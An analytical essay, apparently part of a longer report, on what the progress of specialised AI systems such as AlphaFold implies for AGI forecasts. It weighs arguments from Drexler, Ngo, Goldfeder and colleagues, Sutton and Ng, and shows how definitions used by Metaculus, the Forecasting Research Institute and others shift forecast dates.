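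The investment firm Bridgewater may have found a more durable advantage. With the AI company Thinking Machines, it fine-tuned a model on how its investors work through problems. The model reached 85% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of the leading general-purpose models. It made about 30% fewer errors than they did, which implies they were right about 79% of the time. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor think the lead may last because outside developers can't see the firm's private knowledge, but they also ask whether employees will want to teach a model that could replace them. The model is large despite its low cost, as it is based on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters.

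Falling prices could also erode the savings. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running language models at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, matching today's leading models would cost a fourteenth as much in about 14 months. Bridgewater could keep its cost advantage by repeating the fine-tuning on cheaper base models as they appear. A company with dozens of specialised models would have to do this for each one, and might spend less overall by paying more per request for one general-purpose model.

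## What the difference in speed implies for forecasts

People have drawn four main conclusions from the progress of specialised AI. Some take it as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental work people can do, is near. Some expect specialised systems to do so much of the work that a single general system will matter less. Others expect general-purpose models to absorb the specialised ones, and still others expect specialised tools to speed up AI research. None of these conclusions follows from the records of individual fields alone. Forecasters who agree on all the evidence can still give dates for AGI that are ten years apart if they define it differently.

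### Breakthroughs as a sign that AGI is near

Only some of the causes of sudden advances in specialised AI, such as AlphaFold2's in 2020, also apply to general-purpose models. This weakens the argument from breakthroughs, which is that general-purpose models will soon make similar advances in most kinds of work because the same causes apply to them.

Specialised and general-purpose models benefit from the same hardware and methods. Chips that train a protein predictor faster also train a chatbot faster. Researchers first used the transformer to translate text, and it later improved image upscalers and the chess engine Leela.

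Training data from one field usually aren't useful in another. AlphaFold2 learned from decades of measured protein structures and from evolutionary information in sequence alignments, neither of which helps a model negotiate a contract. Protein researchers also have an exact score to improve, whereas two lawyers may disagree about which contract is better.

Suppose a specialised field improves tenfold in a year. If better chips contribute a factor of 1.5 and widely useful methods a factor of 1.3, the remaining factor of 5.1 comes from the field's own data and design choices. Better chips and widely useful methods would together improve a general-purpose model only about twofold (1.5 × 1.3), and its developers may already have had that gain, as they did with the transformer, which specialised fields adopted later. Reinforcement learning was used in specialised models first. DeepMind used it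 to master board games before developers used it to train general reasoning models.

How far a breakthrough should move a forecast also depends on how the forecaster heard about it. Suppose that each of ten narrow fields has a 10% chance of a breakthrough in an ordinary year and a 20% chance if AGI is near, and that a forecaster puts the probability that AGI is near at 40%. If the forecaster chose one field in advance and then saw a breakthrough there, they should raise that probability to 57%. If they hear only that at least one of the ten fields had a breakthrough, they should raise it to 48%. This news is weak evidence because the chance of at least one breakthrough is 65% in an ordinary year (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 89% if AGI is near (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Most people hear about breakthroughs the second way, because journalists report on whichever field has just had one.

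In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the linear model of AI progress behind the argument. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. If they are right, superhuman protein prediction is weak evidence of how soon AI will match people at other work.

General-purpose models' scores on different tests tend to rise together, but each model's scores come from one system, whereas AlphaFold and a chatbot are separate systems. Leaps in many unrelated fields at once would be better evidence of a common cause. The clearest leaps so far came years apart, in structure prediction for single proteins by 2020, learned weather models around 2022 and image upscaling in 2025.

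The same reasoning applies to slow progress. The 20-month doubling time of Tesla's driving software is little evidence that AGI is far away, unless the definition of AGI includes driving.

### Many services instead of one general system

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that AI could reach and exceed human ability at every task without anyone building a single general agent. His slides for a workshop in January 2019, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, reduce the argument to a chain of short questions and answers. With the steps between them filled in, it runs as follows:

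1. AI systems come from research and development, and people use them to perform tasks, which Drexler calls services.
2. AI will gradually automate human tasks.
3. Research and development consists of such tasks, so AI will gradually automate it too.
4. Developers will then be able to supply a new service for almost any task.
5. A collection of services that can keep adding to itself has the abilities people expect of AGI, so a single general agent would add little.

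Drexler gives the example of a very good translation service, which might need deep knowledge of history, law and chemistry but would use it only to translate. A service in his sense therefore has a specialised role but may have broad knowledge. A general-purpose model that a company uses only for translation would qualify. So his argument doesn't require specialised models to improve faster than general-purpose ones, although people sometimes cite it as if it did.

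Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepts part of this forecast. He thinks AI services will probably be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system is superhuman at nearly everything. For example, a deep learning system trained on court documents might imitate lawyers well enough to do most of their work without understanding law as they do.

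Ngo's main objection is that many complex tasks don't divide into separate parts. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. People can design the parts and the connections between them, but Ngo expects a system that learns its own internal structure to do better. He adds that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it would probably be more efficient to build those faculties once.

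Something also has to choose and combine the services. Ngo argues that a coordinator able to do this for any new task would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans, which would make it much like the general system that Drexler considers unnecessary. He expects Drexler to reply that the coordinator could itself consist of limited services. They would then disagree about how well such a divided system could compete.

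Later tests of agents give some support to both. In protein design with Rosetta, random choices did almost as well as most language models, so the coordinator mattered little once people had designed a good procedure. In formal mathematics, the choice of general-purpose model mattered more than the choice of specialised prover. Neither test involved a task as open-ended as writing an essay or running a company.

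Cost is another reason to expect many of the services to be built on general-purpose models. Suppose it costs $50 million to train a service from scratch, or $1 billion to build a general base model and $5 million to adapt it to each task. Ten services would cost $500 million from scratch and $1.05 billion with the base model. A hundred would cost $5 billion from scratch and $1.5 billion with the base model. The base model is cheaper from 23 services upwards.

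How developers build AI services also affects when those services arrive. Services trained separately would arrive one by one, as each became worth its cost, whereas many services adapted from a shared base model would arrive soon after each better version of that model. In the second case, a forecaster who had watched narrow fields advance one at a time could be surprised by how many kinds of work AI took over at once.

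### The case for embracing specialisation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further than Drexler and argue that AGI is the wrong goal. One of them is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. They propose aiming for AI that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

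They argue partly from the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is better than all others on every possible problem. For example, if every continuation of a sequence of coin flips is equally likely, no rule for predicting the next flip is right more than half the time. A method can do better only by making assumptions that suit some problems and not others.

The theorem is true, but it covers all possible problems, most of which have no pattern and interest no one, so it can't show how much structure real tasks share. The tasks people pay for have a great deal in common. Most involve language, cause and effect, or physical objects, so a method that suits one may well suit others. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves note that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure.

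Their more practical argument is that resources are limited, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat one that spreads the same resources over many. When tasks compete for a network's capacity, learning one can also make the network worse at another. Their main example is AlphaFold, and they doubt that an AI built to fold both proteins and laundry would beat a specialist at either.

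But general-purpose and specialised models don't have equal resources. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much computing as the largest known biology run. If a developer divided that computing evenly among 100 fields, each would still get five times as much as the largest known biology run used. Extra computing doesn't replace missing measurements, so this argument is weaker for RNA than for programming, where OpenAI's o3 overtook a system specialised for one contest.

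Some large models send each input to a few of their many internal sub-networks. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialisation too, and take it as a sign that breadth works best through specialised parts. If specialisation inside a model counts, a single general-purpose product could do all the work and still confirm their view. Their claim would then be about how engineers should build AI, and forecasters could not use it to predict whether specialised or general-purpose models will lead.

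Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence isn't general, since even the world's best chess player is weak compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected to an earlier version of this argument. Hassabis replied that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning skill in every computable environment. He argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny part of what is computable.

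A forecast needn't change even if both sides are right about brains. An AI that could do everything people are paid to do would transform the economy even if, like people, it failed at nearly all computable tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that an intelligence doesn't have to be general to be extremely useful.

### General-purpose models absorbing specialised ones

People who expect general-purpose models to absorb specialised ones often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Drawing on 70 years of AI research, Sutton argues that methods that can use more computing eventually perform best, because computing keeps getting cheaper. He says that researchers who build their own knowledge of a field into a program do better at first, but their progress levels off, while search and learning keep improving as computing grows.

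Sutton's lesson favours general-purpose models only if a model trained on everything makes better use of computing than one trained on a single domain, and he doesn't argue for this. He uses "general methods" to mean search and learning, and in most of his examples people apply them to one kind of task. The program that beat Kasparov in 1997 used massive search, but only to play chess. AlphaFold2 and the leading image upscalers also learn from large amounts of data, so their success is compatible with his lesson.

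Goldfeder and colleagues use the same distinction to defend their position. They agree with Sutton that expert knowledge becomes less useful as computing power grows. They argue that engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein predictor, but that the predictor will still benefit from specialising in proteins.

The case for absorption therefore rests on two other claims. The first, that developers of general-purpose models have far more money, is true. The second, that learning one subject helps with others, holds only in some fields. Networks first trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as a retinal specialist on three of four eye tasks, and a trillion-parameter science model overtook a small biology model after training on the same underlying data. But the largest protein language models predict the effects of mutations worse than medium-sized ones,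 and a chatbot is unlikely to match Stockfish at chess.

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng questions how general the progress of general-purpose models is. He writes that early language models gained broad knowledge from the public web, but developers have now used nearly all the open information there. To improve a model in one programming language, or in a niche of medicine or finance, they often have to find or generate data for that area, then clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments in which it practises a narrow set of tasks.

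If Ng is right, general scores rise partly because developers take on many specialised projects, so a rise is weak evidence about fields in which no developer has started one. Suppose there are 400 fields and developers can improve 40 a year. Covering all 400 takes ten years if nothing carries over between fields, but five if work on each field also brings one other up to standard. Estimates of how fast general-purpose models will cover other fields therefore depend on how much carries over, and developers rarely publish measurements of that.

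Ng expects piecemeal improvements and models' limited ability to generalise to keep driving rapid progress. One of his examples, that models can't use simple websites reliably, already looks dated given recent scores on computer-use tests. That improvement fits his account, because computer use is valuable and easy to practise in simulation, but it would also fit models having become better at learning in general. Testing models on new kinds of software for which nobody had built practice environments would help distinguish between these explanations.

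Ng's account also suggests that developers will first extend general-purpose models to fields with many paying customers and cheap ways to make data, such as programming and office work. Fields that need expensive measurements, such as RNA structure, will probably come later, even if they are no harder in principle.

A general-purpose model can also gain a specialised model's abilities by using it as a tool, as an agent does when it runs the chess engine Stockfish. Forecasters have to decide whether that counts as the general-purpose model's own ability, and their definitions of AGI often leave this unclear.

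### Specialised tools that speed up AI research

Specialised AI could bring AGI closer by speeding up AI research, even if none of its abilities carry over to general-purpose models. For this to happen, the specialised tools must improve something that AI developers depend on, that limits the speed of their research, and that has no easy substitute. Many impressive specialised systems don't improve anything AI developers depend on.

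| Specialised tool | Possible benefit to AI research | Likely importance |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design programs | More computing for the same money | Potentially large, but slow to take effect |
| Searches for better network designs and training settings | Better models from the same computing | Moderate |
| Provers for formal mathematics | Checking software and theoretical results | Small so far |
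| Image upscalers | Cleaning up some training images | Very small |
| Protein predictors and weather models | Almost none, apart from attracting money and talent | Very small |

The ratings in the table are rough judgements, but they show why a field's success is a poor guide to its effect on AI research. Doubling the quality of image upscaling would hardly matter to language model developers, while a chip design that used 10% less energy could benefit every training run.

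Drexler gives examples of specialised search from 2017, including programs that looked for better network designs, training settings and rules for adjusting a network during training. He says people still had to define what the programs would search through, and he expected that to remain true for some time. But he argues that even narrow automation could greatly speed up research, because it lets people test their ideas and combine them with existing methods more quickly.

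A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much depends on the tasks left over. If a tool makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose chip design takes up 5% of the work on a project and a tool makes it ten times as fast. The project then goes 1.05 times as fast, and even an instantaneous tool would barely improve on that. If programming is 40% of the work, a tool that makes it three times as fast makes the project go 1.36 times as fast. These figures include only the time saved, not the benefit of a better chip, which comes later because engineers still have to manufacture the chip and install it in data centres.

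The most serious objection is that general-purpose models now do much of the AI-assisted work in AI research. They write the code, run the experiments and summarise the results, and they may take over more of the work of deciding what to search for. If so, AI speeds up AI research mainly through general-purpose progress. Specialised tools would still add to this, since twelve tools that each made the whole process 3% faster would together make it 43% faster. But forecasters should look for such gains in how AI laboratories run rather than in the results of protein contests.

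Some experts think this feedback could cause an explosion of AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. It designed one round of questions around this feedback, as it explains in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

### How a definition can move the date by ten years

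Suppose the economy had only three kinds of work, all equally important, and everyone agreed that AI would reach human level in office work in 2027, scientific research in 2030 and physical repairs in 2040. The date of "AGI" would still depend on the definition. The last column of the table shows what happens if a specialised repair robot reaches human level in 2034, but general-purpose systems don't until 2040.

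| Definition of the event | Original date | Date with the specialised robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human level at most tasks | 2030 | 2030 |
| Human level at all tasks, using any mixture of systems | 2040 | 2034 |
| Human level at all tasks, using one unified system | 2040 | 2040 |

A breakthrough changes a forecast only if it affects the domain that determines its date. The repair robot doesn't change a forecast about most tasks. A breakthrough that moved the forecast for scientific research from 2030 to 2028 would leave forecasts about all tasks unchanged.

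The forecast also depends on how forecasters weight tasks. If they weighted tasks by wages, and repairs made up 60% of wages, AI would not be able to do most work until it could do repairs. The date for "most tasks" would then move from 2030 to 2040 without any change in the technology.

Uncertainty makes forecasts even later when the definition requires AI to reach human level at everything. Suppose AI has a 95% chance of reaching human level in each of 20 occupations by some date. If the occupations are independent, the chance that it reaches human level in all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If success in one guarantees success in the rest, the chance is 95%. Independent progress is more plausible if each field needs its own specialised model, while linked progress is more plausible if one base model serves them all. The forecast therefore depends on whether the models are specialised or general-purpose,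 even when the chance for each occupation is the same.

### What current forecasts ask

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about AI that can do nearly all office and professional work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. AGI counts as achieved when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

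In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. News reports often leave out the condition. Half of the experts' 80% falls by 2050, so the overall probability by then is 40%. They put three quarters of it before 2065, so the overall probability reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

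The strict wording probably explains much of the late date, since one occupation that is hard to automate can delay the event. A footnote in the same publication instead describes AGI as a system that exceeds top human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher standard for each task but allows whole occupations to be exceptions, so a system could meet it in a different year.

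General-purpose models may also beat the panel's short-run forecast. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI could complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours on METR's test with 80% reliability. METR had already reported 3 hours and 6 minutes in May of that year. If the final figure is well above 3.4 hours, the experts' later dates may be somewhat too late as well, though a software test is weak evidence about the slowest occupation.

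The forecasting platform Metaculus asks when a "general AI system" will pass four tests, and has a separate question about a "weakly general" one. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the stricter question, gives the full criteria. The system must:

- pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to expose it as a machine, using text, images and audio
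- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, with suitable robotic equipment
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

A system must pass all four tests, so the date depends on whichever is passed last. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that robotics is lagging, which makes the definition harder to meet than one about remote work. It also describes the definition as too easy in another respect, because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific insights.

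A list of Metaculus questions from July 2026 gives a median of September 2027 for the first weakly general AI system and November 2030 for the first general one. Another copy of the list with the same date gives August 2028 and October 2032. The true medians are therefore uncertain by a year or two, but in both copies the median for the more strictly worded question is three to four years later. An August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032, so it is unclear whether forecasters have since moved the date earlier.

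Comparing the two Metaculus questions tests the effect of definitions better than comparing Metaculus with the Forecasting Research Institute, because both questions appear on the same platform. The institute's panel consists of different people forecasting something different. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. It cites a 2022 survey in which 33 superforecasters, using the Metaculus definition, gave a median probability of only 25% that AGI would arrive by 2048, though ChatGPT later led many people to expect it sooner.

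The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI timelines, uses a seemingly simpler definition of AGI: AI that is at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". A reader of its blog objected that the group hasn't specified what "virtually" means. This definition would exclude the physical repairs in the three-domain example, but the same problem arises among cognitive tasks. If AI matched top experts at every cognitive task except predicting RNA structures, forecasters would disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

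FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared several forecasters using a looser definition of AGI, as AI that can automate most purely cognitive labour at better quality, speed and cost than people. It concedes that this definition is a stretch for some of them. It also reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. It attributes the move to earlier dates to Anthropic's rapid progress, which is evidence from general-purpose models.

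| Forecast | Rule | Can specialised systems help meet it? | Most relevant specialised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Every non-physical occupation | Probably, as parts of one commercial system | The slowest professional fields |
| Metaculus, general AI | All four tests | Not as a mere bundle of separate systems | Robotics |
| AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Unclear | Mental tasks where general-purpose models lag |
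| FutureSearch | Most cognitive labour | Probably | Very little, unless it affects a large share of work |

Of the four, only Metaculus explicitly rules out a collection of specialised parts. The system must be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its answers or report its progress while it assembles the car. A general-purpose model that controlled a specialised robot might qualify, but a set of separate programs joined together would not. If Drexler is right and separate services perform most tasks, AI could transform the economy years before the Metaculus event occurs.

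The definitions show which news should change each forecast, although forecasters may also use evidence that the definitions don't mention. These organisations don't publish how much weight each person gives to specialised AI. If a robot learned to assemble unfamiliar objects, the Metaculus forecast should change a lot and the Forecasting Research Institute's hardly at all. A system that could reliably choose which drug molecules to make would matter more to the institute's forecast, because it would remove an obstacle in a non-physical occupation, and it would leave the Metaculus forecast almost unchanged. A further half-decibel improvement in image upscaling should not change any of these forecasts.
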